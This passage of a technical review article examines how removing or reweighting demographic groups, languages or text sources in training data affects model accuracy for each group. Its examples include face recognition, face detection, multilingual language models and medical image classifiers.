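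Accuracy on Indian faces depends least on training data from the same group, both in percentage points and in relative terms. Removing the Indian photographs multiplies the error rate on Indian faces by 1.6 in the first experiment and 1.8 in the second, while removing the African photographs multiplies the error rate on African faces by 2.8 and 3.3. This may be partly because there were somewhat fewer Indian photographs to remove. But the model still scores above 90 percent on Indian faces after training on none, so it evidently learns most of what it needs from the other groups.

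Indian faces also gain the most from the other groups' data, though they are almost level with African faces by the totals in the table. The totals can miss redundancy, but Indian faces also gain the most in a comparison with models trained on one group alone. In Kolla and Savadamuthu's scores, they gain 7.1 points, compared with 4.6 to 5.1 for the other groups.

If Indian faces need little data of their own, a model should also perform well on them when its training dataset contains few of them. Kolla and Savadamuthu trained a model on MS1MV3, which has about 5 million photographs. Of the faces in it, 76.3 percent are Caucasian, 14.5 percent African, 6.6 percent Asian and only 2.6 percent Indian. The model scored 97.3 percent on Indian faces, its second-best result, compared with 96.8 percent on African faces and 96.4 percent on Asian faces.

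RFW and MS1MV3 come from the same larger collection and, as Huber and colleagues note, share some people, which weakens that test. They tested two ready-made models trained on CASIA-WebFace, an unbalanced dataset with no such overlap. Indian faces again came second, at about 88 percent in both models. Caucasian faces scored about 93 percent, African faces 85 to 86, and Asian faces 84 to 85.

### When disparity falls because a group gets worse

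Removing a group usually makes a model's scores more unequal across groups, because the removed group's score drops most. Removing Caucasian faces made the scores more equal in both experiments. Kolla and Savadamuthu calculate the standard deviation with K − 1 instead of K, which makes their published figures about 15 percent higher. The table uses K for both teams.

| Training data | Disparity, Huber and colleagues | Disparity, Kolla and Savadamuthu | Error ratio, Huber and colleagues | Error ratio, Kolla and Savadamuthu |
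|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.64 | 1.86 |
| Without African | 5.79 | 5.06 | 3.86 | 4.27 |
| Without Asian | 4.31 | 4.11 | 3.35 | 3.91 |
| Without Caucasian | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Without Indian | 1.83 | 1.60 | 2.08 | 2.30 |

Removing Caucasian faces lowers disparity from 1.05 to 0.86 in the first experiment and by a negligible 0.02 in the second. The error ratio improves clearly in both, but accuracy falls for every group. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, Caucasian accuracy drops from 95.67 to 90.88, and the other groups lose between 0.5 and 1.0 points. The Caucasian group goes from the highest accuracy to the lowest, but its score is closer to the other groups' scores than before.

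Philosophers call this levelling down, meaning a change that makes people more equal only by making some of them worse off. Anyone who judged the training sets by disparity or error ratio alone would choose the one without Caucasian faces. Checking the lowest group score would have revealed the problem, since it fell from 92.92 to 90.88 in the first experiment and from 94.37 to 92.08 in the second.

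When Hong and colleagues added Caucasian faces to a training set that had none, every group's score rose, but the gap between the best and worst groups widened. Adding African faces narrowed the gap because it raised the score of the group that had started lowest.

### Detecting faces in WIDER-FAIR

A face detector draws a box around each face in a picture but doesn't need to identify the person. Moussi and colleagues used YOLOv5, a popular object detector, and their own dataset, WIDER-FAIR, which has 16,256 images and is about 71 percent White. One person labelled every face by hand.

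The detector counts as having found a face if its box overlaps enough with the correct one. The measure of overlap, intersection over union, is the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Moussi and colleagues averaged recall over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.65. With size-matched removal and three runs per condition, they obtained these results:

| Group removed | Recall on Asian faces | Recall on Black faces | Recall on Indian faces | Recall on White faces | Disparity |
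|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.920 | 0.857 | 0.915 | 0.895 | 0.025 |
| Black | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.900 | 0.033 |
| Indian | 0.908 | 0.865 | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.021 |

The baseline had a disparity of 0.024. It already did worst on Black faces, and slightly worse on White faces than on Asian and Indian ones.

Black faces are the only group whose recall is lowest when the group is left out of training, at 0.835 against 0.857 and 0.865 in the other two runs. Recall on Asian faces is highest when the training set contains no Asian faces. Recall on Indian faces is 0.920 without Indian faces in the training set, as high as in any other run. Differences of about 0.01 between averages of three runs may be chance, but there is no sign that the detector needs to train on Asian or Indian faces to find them.

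Moussi and colleagues conclude that excluding Black faces increases disparity more than excluding any other ethnic group. Their experiments support this for only three of the four groups, because no run removes White faces. Such a run would be difficult in a size-matched design, because it would remove 71 percent of the data and every other model would also have to train on less than a third of the images. But because White faces are such a large share of the dataset, they may well account for most of the detector's performance on the other groups. Without that run, the experiment can't show which group benefits most from the others' data.

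It partly answers the question under the other two readings of "served best". Asian and Indian faces have the highest recall and seem to depend least on data from their own group. Black faces rank last on both measures.

### Removing women or men

Moussi and colleagues repeated the experiment, removing one sex instead of one ethnicity. Recall was much lower than in the ethnicity runs, so the two tables aren't directly comparable.

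| Training data | Recall on women's faces | Recall on men's faces | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sexes | 0.760 | 0.730 | 0.015 |
| Without women | 0.745 | 0.731 | 0.007 |
| Without men | 0.788 | 0.711 | 0.038 |

Removing women cuts disparity by half, from 0.015 to 0.007, almost entirely because the model detects women less well. Their recall falls by 0.015, while men's rises by only 0.001. This is levelling down, as with Caucasian faces, but here the lowest group score doesn't show it. Men have the lowest recall before and after the removal, and it barely changes, so the loss for women is visible only in the separate scores.

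Removing men raises women's recall by 0.028. The scaling law predicts a gain because additional photographs of women replace those of men. It also predicts a gain for men when photographs of men replace those of women, but their recall hardly rises. Perhaps the detector had already learned most of what it could from photographs of men.

The dataset serves women a little better than men by both measures. Women have higher baseline recall, and their own contribution is slightly smaller, at 0.015 against 0.019 for men.

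### Why recognition depends more on a group's own faces

Removing African faces from the training set roughly triples the recognition error on African faces. Removing Black faces from the detector's training set raises the share of Black faces it misses by only 15 to 22 percent, compared with the other reduced models. Removing Asian faces more than doubles the recognition error on Asian faces but doesn't make detection of them worse.

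The most plausible explanation is that the two tasks require different knowledge. To detect a face, a model has to distinguish faces from everything else in the picture. It can learn this from photographs of any group, because all groups share eyes, a nose and a mouth in the usual arrangement. To recognise a face, a model has to distinguish people within a group by the features in which they differ. If the training set has no African faces, the network gets no training in telling two African people apart. In the scaling law, most of the reducible error in detection would be in the term that shrinks with data from any group. Much more of the reducible error in recognition would be in the term that shrinks only with the group's own data.

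This is an inference, since none of these experiments compares the two tasks on the same photographs, but some measurements on the recognition models support it. Kolla and Savadamuthu used the Calinski–Harabasz index to measure how strongly the embeddings of the test faces cluster by ethnicity. The index is high when the groups are far apart relative to the spread within each group.

| Training data | Clustering of all four groups | Own contribution of the removed group |
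|---|---|---|
| All groups | 293.5 | – |
| Without African | 863.0 | 11.80 |
| Without Asian | 796.0 | 8.77 |
| Without Caucasian | 511.1 | 4.89 |
| Without Indian | 329.1 | 3.43 |

The more the clustering increases, the more accuracy the missing group loses. For the model trained without African faces, the clustering index is only 218.3 when calculated on just the three groups in the training set, so most of the increase comes from the African faces. The network apparently places these faces in a cluster of their own, where different people lie close together, so it separates them from the training groups better than it separates them from each other. Kolla and Savadamuthu had expected the opposite, that a model would cluster the groups it had trained on more strongly than those it had not.

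The index alone isn't proof of this, because it also rises if a cluster moves further away without becoming tighter. But Hong and colleagues found that a group's score rises as the difference in similarity between same-person pairs and different-person pairs grows. Crowded embeddings would reduce that difference.

Huber and colleagues looked for the cause in the images by erasing one narrow band of frequencies at a time from both photographs in a pair and measuring how much the similarity changed. An image is a sum of patterns, with low frequencies carrying broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies carrying fine detail.

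The baseline relied more on low frequencies for African faces than for the other groups. Training without African faces increased this reliance and made the middle frequencies less important. Removing Indian data also made low frequencies more important for Indian faces. For Asian faces, the lowest band became less important but a nearby band became more important. These shifts suggest that a network trained without data on a group often falls back on coarse features, which are less useful for telling similar people apart. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that an image with a missing frequency band is unlike the training images, so the network's response to it may be partly an artefact.

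People also usually recognise faces of their own race better than others, which psychologists call the other-race effect. Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, recorded the brain activity of East Asian and White participants as they looked at faces. Other-race faces could be told apart less accurately from the recordings, and the brain's representations of them lay closer together. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* uses face-recognition networks to study the effect, because an experimenter can control every face a network has seen, which is impossible with a person.

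The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to the task. RFW consists of deliberately hard pairs, while Moussi and colleagues removed the blurriest and most hidden faces from their data. Easier tests leave less room for performance to drop. Each group also makes up about a quarter of BUPT, but the three smaller groups in WIDER-FAIR together make up only 29 percent. If the full training set contains few Asian faces, removing them may change little because the detector had learned little from them.

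A group's small share of the training data can explain a small drop when that group is removed, but not why the score is so high. The detector finds 92 percent of Asian faces after training on none, a higher percentage than it finds of White faces in any of the three runs. The recognition models trained without Asian faces score only 84 to 86 percent on them, on a test where guessing gives 50 percent.

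## Removing a language or a text source from a language corpus

Languages differ even more than the ethnic groups in the face datasets in how much they depend on their own training data. In one experiment, removing the Turkish training data lowered the score on Turkish by 0.8 points, while removing the data from all the other languages lowered it by 15.8 points.

Languages make convenient groups because software can label the language of a web page automatically. The groups are extremely unequal in size. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a large study of multilingual training, reports that MADLAD-400, a collection of web text in more than 400 languages, has 2.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in English, 7.9 billion in Hindi and 770 million in Swahili. Languages also overlap. Spanish and Portuguese, for example, share an alphabet, much of their vocabulary and most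 of their grammar, so text in one can teach a model a lot about the other.

As with BUPT's ethnicity labels, imperfect labels make the removal incomplete, because texts that are supposedly in one language often contain passages in another.

### Measuring contributions with pairs of languages

A full removal matrix for 100 languages would require 101 models, and a single large language model can cost millions of dollars to train. Researchers therefore use small models, short training runs and datasets with only two languages.

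Malkin, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2022), in *A Balanced Data Approach for Evaluating Cross-Lingual Transfer*, did all three. They took 10 million characters of Wikipedia text in each of 22 languages and trained small models to fill in hidden words. One training run took about 80 to 120 minutes on a single graphics card. They trained a model on each language alone and on each pair, then calculated

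$$F(s \to t) = \frac{S(s \text{ and } t,\ t) - S(t \text{ alone},\ t)}{S(t \text{ alone},\ t)},$$

where S(s and t, t) is the score on language t of a model trained on both languages. The numerator is the contribution of s to t in a dataset with two groups. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the hidden word is the model's first guess, 1/2 if it is the second, and so on. A language with a high total contribution to the others is a donor, and one that gains a lot from the others is a recipient.

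Malkin and colleagues repeated the training for six of the languages with five seeds. Those averages give the following values of F, in percent.

| Language added | German | English | Hebrew | Nepali | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | – | 27 | 10 | 48 | 29 | 2 |
| English | 21 | – | 6 | 48 | 26 | 1 |
| Hebrew | 26 | 31 | – | 68 | 40 | 4 |
| Nepali | 16 | 14 | 4 | – | 22 | 0 |
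| Hindi | 15 | 19 | 10 | 60 | – | 5 |
| Japanese | 33 | 41 | 22 | 87 | 55 | – |

Japanese is the best donor to every other language but gains almost nothing itself. Nepali gains the most but helps the others little. English is a fairly weak donor.

The size of these gains depends heavily on the baseline, which is the score of the model trained on one language. For Nepali, the baseline is 15.1 in the five-seed check, with a standard deviation of 0.4, but 24.2 in the results for all 22 languages, and chance differences between seeds can't explain that gap. With the higher baseline, adding English would lower the Nepali score by about 8 percent instead of raising it by 48 percent. The order of the donors within a column would not change, because every entry in the column uses the same baseline. The ranking of donors is therefore more reliable than the finding that some languages harm others.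 The full matrix has some negative entries, such as Korean's effect on Arabic, while the six-language check has none.

A model trained on a pair also sees twice as much text as a model trained on one language. Malkin and colleagues controlled for this in a second experiment, which amounts to size-matched removal. They trained models on six languages plus four strong donors (Japanese, Telugu, Finnish and Russian), and a control model on the six languages alone, each on 100 million characters. They then trained the models to label parts of speech in one of the six languages and tested them in another. The model with the strong donors scored 28.1 and the control 27.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. With four weak donors, including English, the score was 26.9. When the models were tested in the language they had learned the task in, the control did best, at 61.9 against 61.4 with the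 strong donors. Good donors seem to help a model transfer a task from one language to another, but the effect is small, and within one language, more text in the six languages was slightly better.

Longpre and colleagues used much larger models, with 2 billion parameters, and measured contributions in training text instead of accuracy. Suppose a model trained only on language t reaches a certain loss (its error in predicting text) after d tokens. A second model, trained on half s and half t, reaches the same loss after σ tokens. The transfer score is

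$$\text{transfer}(s \to t) = \frac{2d - \sigma}{d}.$$

The score is 0 at σ = 2d, because the second model has then seen exactly d tokens of t and the text in s made no difference. If the second model needs only 1.8d tokens in total, the score is 0.2, and the text in s has replaced a tenth of the text in t. A negative score means that the model needed more text in t when trained with s than without it.

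Their matrix covers 38 languages, but they trained models on pairs drawn from only ten of them. They estimated the remaining scores from the results of further training an existing multilingual model on one language at a time. In cross-validation on the measured pairs, the estimates explained 85 percent of the variance. That accuracy is good for pairs among those ten widely used languages, but it is less certain for the other 28, because no measured pairs included them.

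How much one language helps another can also differ greatly between a dataset with only those two languages and a dataset with many. Spanish may help Portuguese a lot when it is the only other language, but hardly at all when the dataset also contains Catalan, French and Italian. Pairwise scores don't measure this redundancy, so a language that helps a lot in pairs could still have a contribution near zero in a leave-one-out experiment.

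### Script, family and the role of English

Training on one language can improve a model's score on another even when the reverse isn't true. Longpre and colleagues found practically no correlation between the effects in the two directions (r = −0.11). In the 22-language study, the correlation was moderately negative. Training on Finnish raised the score on German by about half, while training on German lowered the score on Finnish by about a quarter.

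Both studies found that a shared script matters. In *ATLAS*, the average transfer score is −0.23 for language pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. By the formula above, a model trained on an average pair with a shared script needs about 12 percent more text in the target language than a model trained on that language alone. With different scripts, it needs about 20 percent more. Longpre and colleagues found that a shared language family also helps, while Malkin and colleagues found that it had no significant effect.

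The two studies also disagree about English. It is among the five best donors for 19 of 30 languages in *ATLAS*, but among the weakest of the 22 in the earlier study. The difference may come from the texts more than from the language. English web text covers a very wide range of subjects, and a model can train on billions of words of it without repeating text. English didn't have that advantage in the earlier study, because Malkin and colleagues gave every language the same small amount of encyclopedia text. Removing English from a real corpus removes both the language and an unusually varied collection of text, so the result can't show which mattered.

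If the other languages have plenty of their own text, losing English may not matter much. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 30 languages, with and without English. They used both of the main removal designs:

- **Plain removal.** The other languages always had 90 billion tokens, and English came on top. Their loss was about the same without any English as when English made up 60 percent of the data.
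- **Size-matched removal.** The total was always 100 billion tokens. The other languages' loss was about the same when they had all of it as when they had 60 billion and English had 40 billion.

In the second design, removing English gave the other languages two thirds more text of their own, but even this increase barely helped. They had evidently reached the flat part of the learning curve, where the scaling law predicts that any source contributes little.

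Foroutan and colleagues also compared English with Russian as the main language in a corpus of Slavic languages. The two were about equally useful up to a share of 50 percent. Above that, when the smaller languages had little text left, Russian was slightly better. Using both gave the lowest loss. Similarity between languages seems to matter most when a language has little data of its own.

### Leaving one language out

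Straka (2023), in *ÚFAL CorPipe at CRAC 2023*, ran a leave-one-language-out experiment on coreference resolution, the task of finding all the words in a text that refer to the same person or thing. The training data consisted of 17 corpora in 12 languages. Straka left out each language in turn, trained a model on the rest, and tested it on the omitted language. Straka also trained a separate model on each corpus alone. Each figure below is an average over the best five of seven runs.

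| Test corpus | Trained on all languages | Without the test language | Trained on that corpus alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 57.2 | 56.4 | 41.4 |
| Spanish | 82.8 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Catalan | 81.6 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| Lithuanian | 77.9 | 54.5 | 74.9 |
| Czech (PCEDT corpus) | 80.3 | 56.1 | 79.8 |

Across all 17 corpora, removing a language lowered the score on that language by 13.2 points on average, while training on a single corpus instead of all of them lowered the score by 3.7 points.

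The Turkish corpus contributes the least to its own score and gains the most from other data. By two of the three readings of "served best", the dataset therefore serves Turkish best, even though Turkish has the lowest score of the 17 corpora. Nearly all of the model's ability to do the task in Turkish comes from the other languages, but that isn't enough for a good result.

The Spanish data is clearly redundant with the rest of the dataset. Removing it lowers the Spanish score by 1.9 points, and removing everything else lowers the score by 1.5. The dataset also contains Catalan and French, both close relatives of Spanish. The Czech score depends almost entirely on the Czech data. Some of that dependence may come from annotation rules rather than the language itself, because the rules differ between corpora and a model trained without the Czech corpora could not learn theirs.

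The comparison is uneven because the baseline received a label identifying the corpus each text came from, and the models with a language missing did not. Without the label, the baseline's score on Turkish drops by 2.4 points to 54.8, which is 1.6 points below the model trained without Turkish. Straka reports considerable variation between seeds, so this is weak evidence that the Turkish data does harm, but it supports the conclusion that the data adds very little.

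All of these models started from mT5, which had already been trained on text in many languages. The experiment therefore can't measure how much the model depends on training on any text in a language.

Sankaran, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Few-Shot Contrastive Adaptation for Audio Abuse Detection in Low-Resource Indic Languages*, found that classifiers detected abusive speech better in several Indian languages when trained without data from the language being tested. They used 11,775 audio clips in ten languages. A network pretrained only on audio with English descriptions turned each clip into a list of numbers. For each language, they compared classifiers trained on all ten languages with classifiers trained on the other nine. Leaving the language out improved results for Tamil and, by smaller margins, for Kannada and Bhojpuri. Results for Haryanvi and Gujarati were clearly better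 with their own data.

Removing a language's own data made almost no difference on average. The mean score (macro-F1, which gives abusive and normal clips equal weight) was 76.83 with the language and 76.81 without it. Sankaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers use cues that don't depend on the language, such as tone of voice. This is plausible, since even the full classifiers rely on a network that never trained on any of these languages.

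But the averages are poor evidence for it. For seven of the ten languages, including Tamil and Kannada, the best scores with and without the language's data are identical to one decimal place. Classifiers trained on different data could match by chance for one or two languages, but hardly for seven, so the same runs may have ended up in both tables. The averages differ only because of Bhojpuri, Haryanvi and Malayalam, whose scores differ by 0.1 to 0.4 points. Repeated runs of the full classifiers typically vary by about 1 point, so the gains for individual languages need confirmation too.

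Sankaran and colleagues tested each reduced classifier only on the missing language, so the results can't show which language's data makes up for the loss of Tamil.

### Competition for capacity

Removing many languages at once can improve a model for the ones that remain. Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, studied models that compare a machine translation with a human one and predict the rating a person would give it. They pretrained three small models on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and then again on only the 18 languages relevant to the task. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models trained on fewer languages agreed better with human ratings. The smallest model, with 30 million parameters, improved the most.

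They attribute this to competition for capacity. A model stores what it learns in its parameters, and a small model has too few to represent 104 languages well, so learning about one language limits what it can learn about others. Removing 86 languages leaves more parameters for the other 18.

Longpre and colleagues put this idea into a formula. For a model with N parameters, trained on K languages with D tokens each, the loss on one of the languages is approximately

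$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\varphi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The first fraction is the loss from limited capacity, and the second is the loss from limited data. They estimated φ at 0.11, so the loss from limited capacity rises with every added language. They estimated ψ at −0.04, which means that the model needs slightly less text in each language when it also trains on the others.

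By this formula, going from 104 languages to 18 would reduce the capacity term by 18 percent. That term is larger in small models, so the same percentage reduction improves them more. This fits the pattern Pu and colleagues found, although their models were of a different type and the formula comes from experiments with at most 50 languages.

More training on each language could also explain part of the gain. If the models trained on 18 languages ran for the same number of steps as the others, they trained on each remaining language nearly six times as often on average. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of the extra capacity. The smallest model gained most, which suggests capacity is the cause, but a control with the same amount of training per language would distinguish the two.

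Transfer and competition can occur in the same model. When Pu and colleagues added languages to the later training stage, in which the models learn from human ratings, results improved for languages without ratings. The full 579-million-parameter model benefited more than the smaller ones, and the smallest got slightly worse on Tamil and Japanese.

Longpre and colleagues found that pairs of languages that interfere with each other in small models do so much less in large ones. They estimate that a developer can quadruple the number of languages without losing quality by making the model 1.4 times as large and training it on 2.7 times as much text in total, which is about a third less text per language.

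Foroutan and colleagues found hardly any competition between languages in models with 3 billion parameters. They kept English at 40 billion tokens and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400 within a fixed total of 100 billion tokens. When they sampled the other languages in proportion to how much text exists, the loss on English was 2.678 with either number of languages, so removing 375 languages would not have lowered it. However, the rarest languages have so little text that they took up only a small part of the training. When the researchers gave rare languages a larger share, the loss on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss on other languages rose by up to 0.1. They attribute part of these increases to low-quality text in the rare languages.

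A developer who looks only at the remaining languages will conclude that removing small languages is harmless or even useful. Pu and colleagues kept only the 18 languages that the test required and report no scores for the 86 they removed. The removal harms speakers of those 86 languages, but the harm appears only on the diagonal of the removal matrix, which shows how removing each language affects performance on that same language.

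### Text sources and communities

Researchers can also divide a corpus by source, such as news, books or a particular website. Straka's scores for small corpora suggest that the source can matter as much as the language. One English corpus, ParCorFull, has only 457 training sentences, and its German counterpart contains translations of the same texts.

| Training data | Score on English ParCorFull |
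|---|---|
| English ParCorFull alone | 58.4 |
| With the other English corpus | 61.5 |
| With the German translations | 63.5 |
| All 17 corpora | 66.0 |

The German translations helped more than additional English text from other sources, probably because they share the subject matter and annotation rules. With so little data, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason not to assume language is always the most important division in a corpus.

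In pretraining, the best-known experiment of this kind is *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), also led by Longpre. It removed one domain at a time from the Pile, a large English corpus of web pages, books, scientific papers, legal texts and computer code, and tested 1.5-billion-parameter models on question answering. Removing web pages or books generally lowered performance the most, even though these sources don't specialise in any of the subjects tested. Varied text seems to help models even on subjects it doesn't specialise in, which fits the explanation for the strength of English in *ATLAS*.

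Results like these concern topics and tasks. Few experiments remove text written by people who share a dialect, country or community and then measure how well the model serves those people. One obstacle is that web pages rarely state who wrote them, though software can quickly identify their language. Preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers, would be easier to divide by group, because collectors can ask raters where they live and what they speak at home.

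A score for a whole language can hide large differences among its speakers. If a model does well on English text from the United States and badly on English text from Nigeria, its average for English will mostly reflect whichever variety makes up most of the test set. Sankaran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare speakers or dialects within their ten languages, so we can't tell from the Tamil result whether all Tamil speakers would be equally well off without the Tamil data.

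## Changing a group's share step by step

Removing every African face from BUPT-Balancedface lowered accuracy on African faces by about 12 points. When Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balacing Beyond Discrete Categories*, removed a random half of the African people from the same training set, accuracy on the same test fell by only 1.5 points, from 93.4 to 91.9 percent. For the other three groups, removing half the people lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Across the four groups, these losses were between about an eighth and a quarter of the loss from full removal. The training settings differed between the experiments, but hardly enough to explain such a gap.

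A removal experiment can't show this, because it compares only the two extremes. A graded design adds points in between. The experimenter usually fixes the size of the training set and varies α, the share of it that comes from group g. If S(α) is the resulting score on g, and g's share of the original dataset is α₀, then size-matched removal measures only

$$C(g, g) = S(\alpha_0) - S(0).$$

Many different curves can produce the same difference in score. The score may rise steeply with the first few examples and then level off, in which case a developer could discard most of the group's data with little effect on the score. It may rise in a straight line, so that each example removed lowers the score by the same amount. Or it may stay low until the share passes a threshold, in which case a small amount of new data won't help.

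As in any size-matched comparison, a flat curve means that a group's own examples are about as useful to it as the ones they replace, not that they are useless.

### Sex ratios in skin images

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* by Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) was an early study of imbalance in medical images. It linked underrepresentation of one sex in chest X-ray data to worse results for that sex. In *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models*, Huti, Lee and colleagues (2023) cite the noise that breast tissue adds to women's X-rays as one reason the sexes might not be interchangeable here.

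*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* describes models trained on datasets with 0, 5, 25, 50, 75, 95 and 100 percent women. The researchers selected the images by linear programming, a method for finding the best solution under fixed constraints. Every training set had about 3,500 images, half of them showing malignant lesions, and equal numbers of patients under and over 60 within each sex. So changing the sex ratio didn't change the balance of labels, whereas removing SONIC did. The researchers trained the models with five seeds and tested them on equal numbers of men and women.

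The standard model had a higher AUROC on men when the training set contained 0, 5 or 25 percent women. At 50, 75 and 95 percent women, it did about equally well on both sexes. It did better on women only when the training set was all female, and by a smaller margin than it did better on men when the training set was all male.

So the two sexes seem to need very different shares. The model did as well on men as on women when only 5 percent of the images (about 176) showed men, but it still did worse on women when 25 percent (about 880) showed women. Removing one sex at a time from a balanced dataset would have shown only that the model does worse on whichever sex is missing.

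The researchers suspect that the models rely on cues specific to men, such as body hair, but they didn't test this. They tried two other training methods, one that made the network predict the patient's sex as a second task and one that penalised it for encoding sex. Neither removed men's advantage when most of the training images came from men. With only five seeds, the researchers ran no significance tests. The pattern was weaker on two outside datasets.

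They also varied age, using five brackets. The youngest patients always had the best scores and the oldest the worst, whichever ages dominated the training set. The researchers conclude that age differences come more from the skin itself than from the data. However, the training set weighted towards older patients had only 2,348 images, against 4,120 in the balanced one. The oldest bracket's share rose from 20 to 35 percent, but both sets had about 820 images of the oldest patients, so the experiment can't show whether more such images would have helped.

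Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, found no clear effect of the sex ratio. They used smartphone photographs of 1,179 skin lesions from Brazil and five training mixes, ranging from no women to only women. They tested a neural network and a simpler model based on ten measured features, such as asymmetry and colour. For each model and sex, they fitted a straight line to the scores across the mixes, and no slope differed significantly from zero. Yet the network was significantly more accurate on men (68.7 percent) than on women (65.0 percent).

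If the gap is the same at every sex ratio, collecting more images of women won't close it, but the evidence for a constant gap is weak. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was more than 5 points, which could hide a moderate effect. The network's accuracy on women did rise with the share of women (p = 0.04), but the result missed the threshold of 0.006 that Pedersen and colleagues set because they ran eight tests. A straight-line fit is also a poor way to detect a sudden change between two ratios.

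### Race ratios in prostate scans

Alqarni, Jones and colleagues (2025) varied race instead of sex in *An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI*. Their models marked the prostate in a scan, which helps doctors aim radiotherapy. They matched 32 White and 32 Black patients in pairs of similar age and prostate volume, all scanned at one site with the same type of scanner. Each model trained on 24 patients, of whom 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent were Black. They repeated the training with different patients held out to get test scores for all 32 pairs.

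They measured performance with the Dice coefficient. If A is the region that the model marks and B is the region that an expert marked, it is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the regions don't overlap.

White patients' scores hardly changed with the mix. Black patients' scores rose by about 0.0055 for every 25 percentage points of Black patients in the training set (p = 0.008), or 0.022 over the whole range. When Alqarni and colleagues compared the two races within each mix, only the all-White training set produced a gap with a p-value below 0.05 (about 0.02 in favour of White patients, p = 0.03). Because they made five comparisons, a standard correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold to 0.01, and the gap is no longer significant.

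The trend is better evidence than that single gap because it uses all five mixes. In a graded design, a small effect that is uncertain at any one share can show up as a steady slope across shares. Even so, the evidence that the gap between the races narrows as the share of Black patients grows is marginal (p = 0.041).

On three of the four performance measures, the even mix gave the best results for both races. An experiment that trained models only on one race or the other would not have shown this. Alqarni and colleagues speculate that the Black patients' scans varied more, so that a model trained on them also worked for White patients. They also trained a model on 385 public scans from patients of unknown race. This model had median Dice scores of 0.87 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients, a difference that wasn't significant.

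### Eighty-nine mixtures of faces

*Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* covers far more mixes. The researchers trained models on each of BUPT's four groups alone, on an even mix of all four, and on 84 mixes in between. Every training set had 90,000 images (5,000 people with 18 photographs each), compared with about 900,000 in the removal experiments, so all the scores are much lower.

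The table shows the five mixes of African and Asian faces, followed by the even mix of all four groups. Scores are accuracies in percent.

| Training data | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Asian | 55.7 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 3.8 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% African, 50% Asian | 72.8 | 68.9 | 74.0 | 72.8 | 1.9 |
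| 75% African, 25% Asian | 76.8 | 70.4 | 76.4 | 76.0 | 2.6 |
| 100% African | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 3.0 |
| 25% of each group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 3.7 |

Without African people in the training set, accuracy on African faces is not much better than guessing. The first 1,250 African people raise it by 15.8 points, and the next 3,750 add only 7.4. If the half-and-half dataset were the baseline of a size-matched removal experiment, African data would have an own contribution of 17.1 points, but the result would not show that half of the African people are enough for 15.8 of those points.

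Accuracy on Asian faces follows a different curve, highest when the training set contains no Asian people and lowest when it contains only Asian people. Replacing a quarter of an all-Asian training set with African people raises accuracy by 4 points, and further replacement changes it little. When the researchers mixed Asian people with Indian people instead, accuracy on Asian faces stayed between 64.7 and 66.2 percent at every share. In these runs, accuracy on Asian faces apparently depends on whether the training set includes some African or Caucasian people. Hong and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added groups, and the pattern conflicts in the same way with the large losses from full removal.

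The mix of 25 percent African and 75 percent Asian faces has the lowest disparity of all 89 mixes. But this is levelling down, because every group scores lower than with the even mix, and the score for Caucasian faces drops by more than 8 points.

Some mixes produce less disparity than the even one without reducing any group's accuracy. With 60 percent African faces and the rest split equally, disparity falls from 3.7 to 3.1. Accuracy rises by 4.3 points on African faces and by 0.1 to 0.6 points on the other groups. With 60 percent Caucasian faces, disparity rises to 4.5.

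An even mix, with the same number of people from each group, can't give the groups equal accuracy if some groups' data is more useful than others'. In a separate experiment that trained each model on one group, with all 7,000 people per group and five trials, the model trained on African faces scored 75.0 percent on Asian faces, while the model trained on Asian faces scored 71.8 percent on Asian faces and 58.6 percent on African ones. Replacing Asian people with African people therefore does little harm to accuracy on Asian faces and greatly improves it on African faces. The researchers link this to the embeddings of African and Caucasian faces, which are more spread out, and suggest that training on such groups teaches the network finer distinctions.

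Their argument for small adjustments is less convincing. They emphasise that raising the African share from 25 to 30 percent lowers disparity from 3.7 to 2.9. But every score corresponds to a whole number of test pairs, which suggests they trained on each mix only once. Of the 22 mixes closest to the even one, 21 have a lower disparity, and disparity falls whichever of the four groups gets the extra people. A smooth curve would not peak exactly at the even mix, so that mix's high disparity probably came from an unlucky run.

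### Which half of a group's data

Two training sets can contain the same share of a group but different people from it. Neto and colleagues tested whether this matters by choosing which half of a group to keep. They trained a classifier to predict ethnicity labels from faces. The more confidently it assigned a person's photographs to a group, the more representative of that group they considered the person. The table shows accuracy on the group that lost half its people.

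| Group halved | All people kept | Random half | Most representative half | Least representative half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
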